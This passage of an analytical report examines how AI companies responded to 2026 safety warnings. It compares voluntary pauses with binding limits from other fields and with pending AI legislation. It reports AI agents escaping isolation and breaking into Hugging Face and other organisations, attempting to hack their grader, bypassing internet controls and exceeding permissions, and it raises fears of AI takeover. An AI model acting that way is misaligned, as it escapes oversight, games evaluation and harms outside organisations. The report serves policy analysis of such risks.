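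Most of the opposition to AI data centres clearly came before the summer's warnings. In May, before the Hugging Face break-in and the executives' calls to slow down, seven in ten Americans already opposed an AI data centre in their own community, according to a Gallup survey reported in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). A Heatmap survey put opposition at 75% in August, and the NBC exit poll put it at 76% in November. These polls allow only a rough estimate of how much the warnings added, because the exit poll covered only voters and many adults don't vote.

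Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published had records in favour of accelerating AI. One can't learn anything from that without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records. The president, also a Republican, had 38% approval, so many of those who lost might have done so even if nobody had mentioned AI.

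## What AI companies did after warnings

Between March 2023 and December 2026, AI companies mostly decided for themselves how to respond to warnings about the speed of development. Their conduct is a rough test of whether warnings work without binding limits. It is rough because nobody knows how fast the companies would have developed AI without the warnings, and because by September 2026 the warnings came so close together that it is hard to tell which one a company was responding to.

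In the table, a change of pace means that some training stopped or started late. Holding back a finished model doesn't count.

| Warning or trigger | Response | Change of pace | Who decided | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023: open letter asks for a six-month pause | Companies keep training | None | Each company | – |
| January 2026: Amodei warns of AI's dangers | A month later, Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | None | Anthropic | The pledge had lasted about two and a half years |
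| June 2026: Anthropic suggests a temporary slowdown | No announced pause | None | Each company | – |
| July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI pauses some training | Partial | OpenAI | Two weeks for one kind of training; the largest run waits until 28 August |
| July 2026: Anthropic finds that its models broke into three organisations | Anthropic pauses its riskier training | Partial | Anthropic | Several weeks |
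| July 2026: employees' letter; September: Amodei's first essay | Promises of outside evaluators, then the White House accord | None required | The companies and the White House | Auditors due by 31 December |
| September 2026: an OpenAI agent gets past internet controls | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | Broad, at one company | OpenAI | Unclear |
| September 2026: worrying tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI holds the model back | None required | OpenAI | Still held back on 18 November |
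| November 2026: no new incident | Anthropic delays its next model | Partial | Anthropic | At least six weeks |

### The 2023 letter and company safety policies

The Future of Life Institute's letter called for a pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and for governments to step in if the companies did not pause quickly. The companies did not pause, and governments did not step in. Google announced in May 2023 that it was training a new model, Gemini, and Musk, who had signed the letter, launched the AI company xAI in July.

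Amodei declined to sign the 2023 call for a pause because he worried that stopping could do more harm than good, according to Banyan Hill's *This AI Insider Is Sounding the Alarm*. He has since compared studying the alignment of those early models to learning human psychology from bacteria. That is a reasonable objection to pausing in 2023, but it doesn't explain how anyone would know when a pause had become worthwhile.

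By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In these policies, the companies name capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons, to copy itself and survive without human help, or to automate AI research. They promise to test whether their models are getting close to these thresholds.

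Under its earlier policy, Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. In February 2026, it replaced this rule with more flexible responses. Semafor quotes a board member who didn't want the company "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments while "competitors are blazing ahead".

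The executive's reason is serious, and it is the same reason that rivals keep going in the race models. But it applied just as well when Anthropic made the pledge. The main change was that Anthropic had come closer to the thresholds. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that by November, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Under the old rule, Anthropic would have had to stop if it reached such a threshold without adequate safeguards.

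In June, between those two events, Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro suggested temporarily slowing frontier development to give society time to adapt. By Anthropic's count, its engineers were then shipping eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* quotes David Sacks, who complained that the company warned of catastrophe and raced ahead anyway: "you want the government to save us from... you". Anthropic had withheld its most powerful model from the public that spring but released it soon after calling for the slowdown, according to a timeline in The Next Web.

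### The summer break-ins and the first pauses

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. The agents were meant to stay isolated, but many got out, broke into Hugging Face and tried to hack the program grading them. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was small.

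On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, some as early as April. One of them, Mythos 5, continued to treat its environment as a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet, according to Fortune (2026). The two companies' accounts of what went wrong are similar, which makes it harder to blame one careless firm.

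OpenAI announced a pause on 18 August, about five weeks after the break-in. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a narrower pause than that headline suggests, with a two-week halt to the training that prepares its latest models for use and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which went ahead on 28 August. Within a week, the company had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship.

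Anthropic's response lasted several weeks. The company stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused the training tasks it considered riskiest, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Both companies asked METR to review what had happened. Fortune quotes someone who responded to Anthropic's announcement by asking the company to act before "any absurd loss of control events" next time.

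Some of the changes outlasted the pauses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and regularly has teams of its strongest models try to escape, so that engineers can find weaknesses. It also monitors most use of its models inside and outside the company. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says that a quarter of the company's production engineering projects stopped during a security sprint so that engineers could work on its defences. These measures probably did more for safety than two weeks without one kind of training, and the company had to give something up for them. They are good evidence that a public accident can change how a company works, but weaker evidence that it changes how fast the company develops AI.

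### September 2026

Warnings from inside the industry had been building up all summer. The employees' petition "Pacing the Frontier" came on 28 July, about a week after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The signatories wanted a power the government could use later rather than an immediate pause by their employers. Amodei borrowed the petition's phrase for his essay, but the petition had no visible effect on any company's training schedule.

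In late August and early September, two researchers left Anthropic and said why. Joe Benton, from its safety team, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety". Jacob Coxon accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Altman then told OpenAI's staff that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rival companies. He had another reason to slow down, because OpenAI was so short of compute that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

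No joint pause followed, but OpenAI soon paused work again on its own. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past the controls on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to that incident, while the Associated Press attributes it to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish report, mentions both and adds that the chatbot incident led to a leak of users' images.

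This was the broadest pause any of these companies announced, and it came within days of the incident. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know how long it lasted. Webtekno reported after 30 November that it was unclear whether the pause was still in effect. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* calls the suspension temporary and says OpenAI announced more powerful models in the following months.

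A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI still listed the model as held back on 18 November. This is the closest case in the record to a safety test stopping a product before it could hurt a customer, but OpenAI made the decision itself. OpenAI says such decisions "may be reviewed" by an internal safety group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. No outsider has to approve a release or the resumption of training.

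Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September. It provides for outside auditors and a board committee at each company, but does not set a pace for AI development. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. The deadline for the auditors is 31 December, so in early December it was too soon to say whether the companies would meet it.

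### Amodei's September essay

Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. Second, he had seen in the Hugging Face break-in how a large group of badly aligned agents behaves. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. His forecast covers March to September 2027, so people will at least be able to check whether models have become that capable.

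His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access that its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The evaluators come first because a promise to go slowly means little if nobody can check whether a company is keeping it. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step alone, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

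Amodei answers his own 2023 objection by saying that researchers now have something worth studying. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so people can learn from them how alignment fails. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. The benefit of delay depends on the same condition in Bostrom's and Gan's models.

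He also thought companies shouldn't wait for legislators. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says that passing laws takes time, so companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime. Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed him, but according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither Altman's reply nor Musk's, which was three words long, endorsed the whole plan.

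### Part 2 and the speed limit

In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei explains why he thinks one company's behaviour can change an industry. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies take an interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top, and admits that it works best when Anthropic is in the lead, which also speeds up the field.

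There is some evidence that safety commitments spread. Anthropic promised embedded evaluators, OpenAI promised them the same day, and a White House document that included outside auditors followed 17 days later. But a company can let evaluators in without slowing down, so this doesn't show that a costly delay would spread too.

Amodei no longer relies on example alone. He wants a law with five parts:

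1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally.
2. Independent testers and auditors examine the models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
4. A new frontier model may not help to improve later ones for 60 to 90 days, or longer if a qualified agency says so.
5. Companies meet set safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

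The law would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and a company that obeyed it could still be sued. Amodei disagrees with people, such as Huang, who think liability is enough without regulation.

The fourth part is the speed limit. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The limit imposes a wait, during which people can study a new model before it starts work on its successor. Anthropic's 14-day version exempts safety research. Amodei calls it an experiment and says the wait may get longer.

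The wait slows research by less than its length suggests, because researchers keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 10% faster. A 14-day wait loses about a day and a half of work at the old speed, and a 90-day wait loses nine days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the 90-day wait loses 90 days of work at the old speed. So the limit hardly affects ordinary improvements and slows sudden jumps much more, which seems to be the intention. It also explains why Andrew Yoon could tell reporters that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating".

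Other critics doubt that the remaining parts would restrain anyone. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes all of them but asks who would judge the risk assessments, since a company could easily write one that meant nothing. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy a state law and kept another for its real decisions. He also reports that the promise to give evaluators employee-like access has "not entirely survived contact with reality", because companies have trade secrets to protect. This matters because Amodei's plan relies on the evaluators to check everything else.

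Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably tell whether a particular model will become dangerous, so approving models one at a time could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval" (essay quoted in Common Dreams). If they are right, testing could make things worse by reassuring people. Supporters of testing would have to reply that the speed limit and the thresholds would still slow companies down when the tests miss something. That is doubtful for the thresholds, because checking whether a company has met them also requires testing.

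Amodei still rejects a full pause, but promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He doesn't say what would change his mind. Until February, Anthropic's policy had at least named a threshold. He also doesn't explain why he expects to notice in time, as thezvi complains. thezvi asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every country joined, since his fear of authoritarian states would then no longer apply.

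### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's reply

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January to better protect the model weights and improve alignment, and says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, and dozens moved earlier. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and fixed over 18,000 security problems.

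Amodei says that no incident, or credible fear of one, caused the delay. That makes it different from every earlier pause, and about the closest any company has come to what was called for in the Fortune reaction.

He calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR found that the length of task AI can reliably complete doubles about every four months. On that trend, if a company runs six weeks late, the tasks its model can handle at any given date are about a fifth shorter than they would otherwise be, which customers would notice. But six weeks is far less than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for in September.

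Altman and Brockman published their own proposal within hours. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They didn't announce a new pause, but pointed to the September one, which they say caused serious competitive harm.

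A limit on intelligence requires a way to measure it. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the score is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture what models gain from reasoning at length before they answer. The figures OpenAI published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Altman and Brockman don't propose anyone to enforce the limits, whereas Amodei does.

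### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside his company. A common complaint is that they would help the leading companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, says in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that these companies can afford large legal teams and would end up writing rules that keep everyone else out. He also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but does not discuss aligning the officials who would be able to shut it down.

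Alberto wrote in September, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. If every company had to keep to the same pace from then on, those two would hold their lead longer.

But Amodei's rules apply only to frontier models. A smaller company could approach the frontier at full speed while the leaders waited, and would face the full burden of the rules only when it got there. In a small example from the autumn, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November while Anthropic was holding back, and says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic's restraint does not seem to have protected its lead. The rules could protect the leaders if they required expensive paperwork from companies far behind the frontier, or let the leaders help choose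 the auditors.

Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer. In Amodei's plan, evaluators would watch companies, but nobody is assigned to watch the agency that could extend a waiting period or block a model.

### Whether the warnings sell shares

Anthropic called for a slowdown in June. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and longtime critic of the industry, said the company was promoting "an option they don't actually plan to take". He described the call as rhetoric that required no sacrifice, made ahead of a share sale. A company that says its product is powerful enough to threaten civilisation is also, in a way, advertising it. By September, as Karpf notes, Anthropic was telling investors that its potential market was worth over $30 trillion.

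The charge was more plausible in June than in December. Anthropic sold its shares to the public on 19 November and announced the delay eleven days later. It would presumably have announced the delay first if it had wanted to use it to attract buyers. The delay also postpones a product the company could have sold. But investors don't seem to have minded. The shares, which had fallen below the offer price of $83 the week before, rose about 8% to nearly $99 in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is very weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that the delay hurt Anthropic badly financially.

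Charlie Bullock proposes a better test, which is to write the strong federal bill that Amodei's essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it. Amodei says advocating for such a law will be one of his top priorities as chief executive. Bullock predicts that the company will keep opposing strong bills, but says he would love to be wrong.

### Whether companies may agree to slow down

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers then get less and pay more. A consumer suit in September objected to coordination between AI companies on these grounds. Good motives are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, although the society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

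Amodei concedes in his first essay that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The companies' legal risk probably depends on what they agree to. An agreement that nobody will train a new model before March clearly restricts output, while a shared method for testing models does not. Anthropic avoided the problem by acting alone when it delayed its model. OpenAI's proposal for common limits without government involvement seems to carry the most legal risk.

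A legal limit on how fast companies develop AI would avoid most of the antitrust difficulty, because each company would be obeying the law and wouldn't need an agreement with its rivals. So the antitrust objection, which people usually raise against slowing down, is at least as good a reason for a government to set the pace.

### Two readings of the record

Supporters of the discuss-and-continue view can argue that disclosure worked. Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July, and about a month later OpenAI had paused some of its training. In September, a pause came within days. Companies cut off internet access during training, let outsiders in and held back a finished model before Congress had passed anything. A legislature would have taken far longer and struggled to design rules for a kind of accident nobody had seen before.

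A supporter of binding limits can accept all of this and point out that the pauses followed break-ins at real organisations, while three years of earlier warnings had stopped nothing. OpenAI's August pause covered part of its training and ended within weeks. The companies decided what to stop and when to start again. Anthropic had also shown in February that it could drop a promise to pause once it became inconvenient.

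Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence for the first reading, because it followed no new accident. But it was a single delay at one company, and the summer's break-ins had happened only a few months earlier. Google's autumn releases support the second reading. Hassabis had agreed with Amodei in September, but the day before Part 2 appeared, Google DeepMind credited Gemini's latest advance to self-improvement. Releases are an imperfect sign of pace, since a company can release models it trained long before, but nothing suggests that Google slowed down.

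Even with sincere pauses like these every year, a company could still speed up overall. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If the speed exactly doubled, a company that stopped all progress for six weeks a year would do work that used to take 92 weeks in the remaining 46. That is 77% more than it used to do in a full year. Anthropic postponed only one stage of its work, so its delay slowed it less than a full stop would have.

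The two readings make different predictions about January, when Anthropic is due to decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to start pretraining. Its rivals may have moved ahead by then. If Anthropic waits longer anyway, that would be strong evidence that a company can restrain itself even when restraint puts it at a disadvantage. If it starts on time, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the safety work succeeded or Anthropic gave in to competition, unless the evaluators inside the company have seen enough to judge and are free to publish what they think.

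## What binding limits have achieved

AI companies ended their 2026 pauses when they chose to. A binding limit takes away that choice, but governments have imposed very few on AI, so most of the evidence comes from other fields. Drug approval and nuclear shutdowns showed the harm caution can cause. Genetic engineering, virus research and the ozone layer show more about whether limits hold.

### Recombinant DNA

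By 1974 biologists could cut a gene out of one organism and splice it into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. That July, eleven of them, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other joined genes from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies inside bacteria. Nobody inspected laboratories, but Berg later wrote that everyone complied.

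The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions that required more secure laboratories and weaker bacteria for riskier experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, made similar precautions a condition of its grants. Committees at each university checked the work, and a scientist who broke the rules could lose funding.

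The NIH rules affected competitors in the race to make human insulin. In 1977 a team in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene using a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the result and repeated the work with an approved piece. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to a British military laboratory because it needed stricter containment than it had at home. Genentech won the race. It was a small private company outside the NIH rules, and it built its gene from chemicals instead of copying human DNA.

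NIH began relaxing the rules at the end of the 1970s as experiments found no harm, and by the early 1980s most of the work was exempt. Nobody has a good estimate of how much harm the delay did, but it can't have been crippling, since the American biotechnology industry developed in those years.

Asilomar is a popular precedent for AI, but the scientists who asked for the halt to recombinant DNA experiments were the ones doing them, and few had a financial stake in the outcome. NIH could then enforce its rules because it funded the research. No agency funds frontier models, so the companies that build them are in much the same position as Genentech, a private company that NIH's rules did not bind.

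### Gain-of-function research

Some virologists make a virus spread more easily, or cause worse disease, to learn how that might happen in nature. This is the disputed part of gain-of-function research. In October 2014, after accidents at US government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects at first, and NIH later let ten of them resume.

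Officials checked compliance mainly by reading proposals and progress reports. In 2016 they let EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that studied bat coronaviruses, continue one project on condition that it stop and tell them if an altered virus grew much better than the original. Five years later, NIH told Congress that the group had not promptly reported such a result, which the group disputed. The check depended on researchers reporting their own results and on everyone agreeing about which results had to be reported.

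Some virologists complained that the pause delayed work on vaccines and animal models of MERS, but nobody measured the loss. The government commissioned a risk assessment of about a thousand pages during the pause. In December 2017 it replaced the pause with a case-by-case review, which covered only a handful of projects over the next few years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for this kind of dangerous research.

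The proposed AI pauses would also allow time for study, and they would lead to the same arguments about definitions and exceptions. But the earlier pause bound only work that the US government paid for, so a laboratory with private or foreign money could legally carry on.

### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They later agreed to phase out these CFCs by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Every country has since joined the protocol.

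Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their production and trade of ozone-depleting gases each year. Members may not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out expensive, and rich members help poorer ones pay for the change. Scientists can also detect violations without any government's help by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Another team traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again.

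A 1997 study for Environment Canada estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the world about $235 billion by 2060 and yield benefits of about $459 billion, not counting some 330,000 skin cancer deaths it would prevent. The ozone layer is slowly recovering.

The limit on CFCs is the most successful of the three, but it is also the least like a limit on AI. Nobody wanted CFCs for their own sake, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell. A government that fears a rival's AI won't accept a slower model as a substitute for a faster one. Training a model also releases nothing that a foreign scientist can sample, although the data centre draws a lot of power. Secret CFC-11 emissions did little lasting damage because ozone loss depends on the total emitted over decades, whereas one hidden superintelligence project could matter more than all the visible ones.

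The ozone treaty relied on countries' need for trade, and the NIH rules relied on research institutions' need for grants. AI companies need chips and customers, so a government that wants to limit them has to use access to one or the other as leverage.

### What AI laws can require

Most existing AI laws require companies to disclose information. The table lists the strongest power each law gives an authority over a frontier model.

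| Law | Strongest power | Start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Make a company publish its safety plan and report serious incidents | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Make a company undergo an independent audit every year | Audits from 2028 |
| China's generative AI measures | Keep a service from the public until it passes a security assessment | August 2023 |
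| EU AI Act | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | August 2026 |

No authority can use any of these laws simply to order a company to stop training.

SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a market value of $1.3 trillion when it sold shares to the public, so the maximum fine for one violation would be less than a millionth of the company's value.

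Under SB 53, a company writes its own safety plan. If it changes the plan significantly, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause nearly two months after the law took effect, and the law didn't require it to keep the pledge. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies an emerging consensus on safety frameworks that companies carry out and publish, which is a consensus on disclosure rather than on limits.

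Even the disclosure requirements have gaps. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York definitions of a critical incident generally require actual harm, such as a death or injury, though they also cover some cases where a model deceives its developer. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so under these definitions OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in unless the agents' behaviour counted as deception.

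New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, which would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor. The final law gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois will add outside audits from 2028, according to *United States*, a summary by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The auditors will check whether companies are complying, which isn't the same as deciding whether a model is safe.

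The EU has gone furthest in setting binding limits on AI. Companies that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations must assess and reduce its large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, and require companies to restrict or recall them. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is more. A company with sales of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion, which is enough to change its behaviour.

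But the EU law generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission also seems to have used only the mildest of its new powers. It has sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to Forkast, a technology news site.

China has the longest-running requirement that AI services get approval before release. A company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could sway public opinion. Officials use the rule largely to control what chatbots tell people, and it doesn't cover models that companies don't offer to the public. Still, China's experience shows that a government can license AI while its companies keep advancing.

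### The models Washington took offline

The strongest binding limit on American frontier models so far came from export-control rules, not an AI law. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. The order gave no details of the security concern, though Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around its safeguards.

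The government let some trusted American organisations have Mythos 5 back from late June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Under the terms reported in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on the release of future models. OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

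So the US government can block a frontier model within hours and without a new statute, which is evidence against the view that the state is always too slow for AI. But the order only restricted who could use two finished models, and did not stop Anthropic from training others. It also addressed only one danger. A month after the controls ended, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 was among the models that had broken into outside organisations during tests. An order about foreign users could not have prevented those break-ins.

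Trump set up a testing programme for new models that was officially voluntary. Later that month, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* described it as licensing in all but name. Its author worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and states that he isn't speaking for OpenAI. He argues that companies in practice needed approval and that nobody knew how to get it, including the officials who gave it. Without a standard, he writes, officials would refuse every request. They approved Fable 5 within three weeks, but his complaint about the missing standard still seems right, because a company can't build a safer model to meet a requirement that nobody has written down.

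### The bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had published three serious bills that would let a regulator block dangerous models, and a fourth that would halt much of frontier development. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the first three. The table gives each bill's status on 4 December.

| Bill | Status | Who tests the models | What the government could stop |
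| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | July version in a House committee; revised text published in November | Licensed private organisations | Development, release or internal use that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Newly introduced in the Senate | Independent organisations | Release of an advanced model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Release of an unacceptably dangerous model, and growth in capability beyond set bounds |
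| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | In committee in both chambers | A new federal department | Superintelligence permanently, and other advanced development until the department has rules |

#### Blocking a model

The July version of FRONTIER sorts companies by size. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any substantial later modification. A company therefore couldn't avoid the rules by training a model to just under the threshold and finishing it later. The top tier, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, covers companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years. They would have to hire licensed organisations to judge whether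 their safety plans are good enough, including for models they use only in-house.

The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order against an "imminent catastrophic risk". Such an order would probably cover a model caught attacking a power grid. It would be much harder to use against the hidden failures that Kokotajlo expects, because a model that behaves well until it is too late gives no sign of imminent risk. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that a draft Anthropic showed lawmakers in October sets a similar test and would also require a judge's order.

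MONITOR, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so officials wouldn't have to prove an emergency. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff blames the profit motive and a "collective action problem", an explanation similar to the one in the race models. However, requiring approval for release wouldn't necessarily stop a company from using a model internally to build the next one.

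SAFE AI deals with that gap. (Senator Mark Warner has used the same name for a different proposal.) Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to outsiders. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow, or how much compute goes into them, and could require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Of the three bills, SAFE AI comes closest to the speed limit Amodei wants.

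CAISI would be allowed, but not required, to set those bounds, so a reluctant administration could leave them unset. The centre may also not be ready for the work. In June, Hyperdimensional reported that senior officials had fired a new head of the centre within days of hiring him, and that staff had spent much of the crisis under an order to stop work.

The timetable is another weakness. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect 18 months after it passed. If the length of tasks AI can reliably complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in that time.

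#### Halting training

The much blunter ban bill, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, has a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of FRONTIER's, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. So the pause would apply even to new models that took only about half as much computing as GPT-4.

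The same compute threshold triggers safety duties in the EU and would trigger a halt under this bill. A threshold only determines which models a rule covers, so the rule's strictness depends on what happens to models above it.

According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, the pause would last until a new cabinet-level department was running and had clear rules and a way to review models. An administration could therefore prolong the pause by never finishing the rules, or end it within months by writing minimal ones. The pause could also end without any progress in alignment research.

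According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department, once established, could inspect models before release and have dangerous ones disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperable. Companies that broke the law could lose their permission to operate.

The permanent ban's definition of superintelligence may be too broad. Crowell & Moring list among its criteria the ability to accelerate AI research and to get into secured systems without authorisation. Existing models do both. If meeting any one criterion were enough, the bill would ban models that companies now sell. If a system had to meet all of them, a developer could perhaps escape the ban by removing one ability.

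#### The votes

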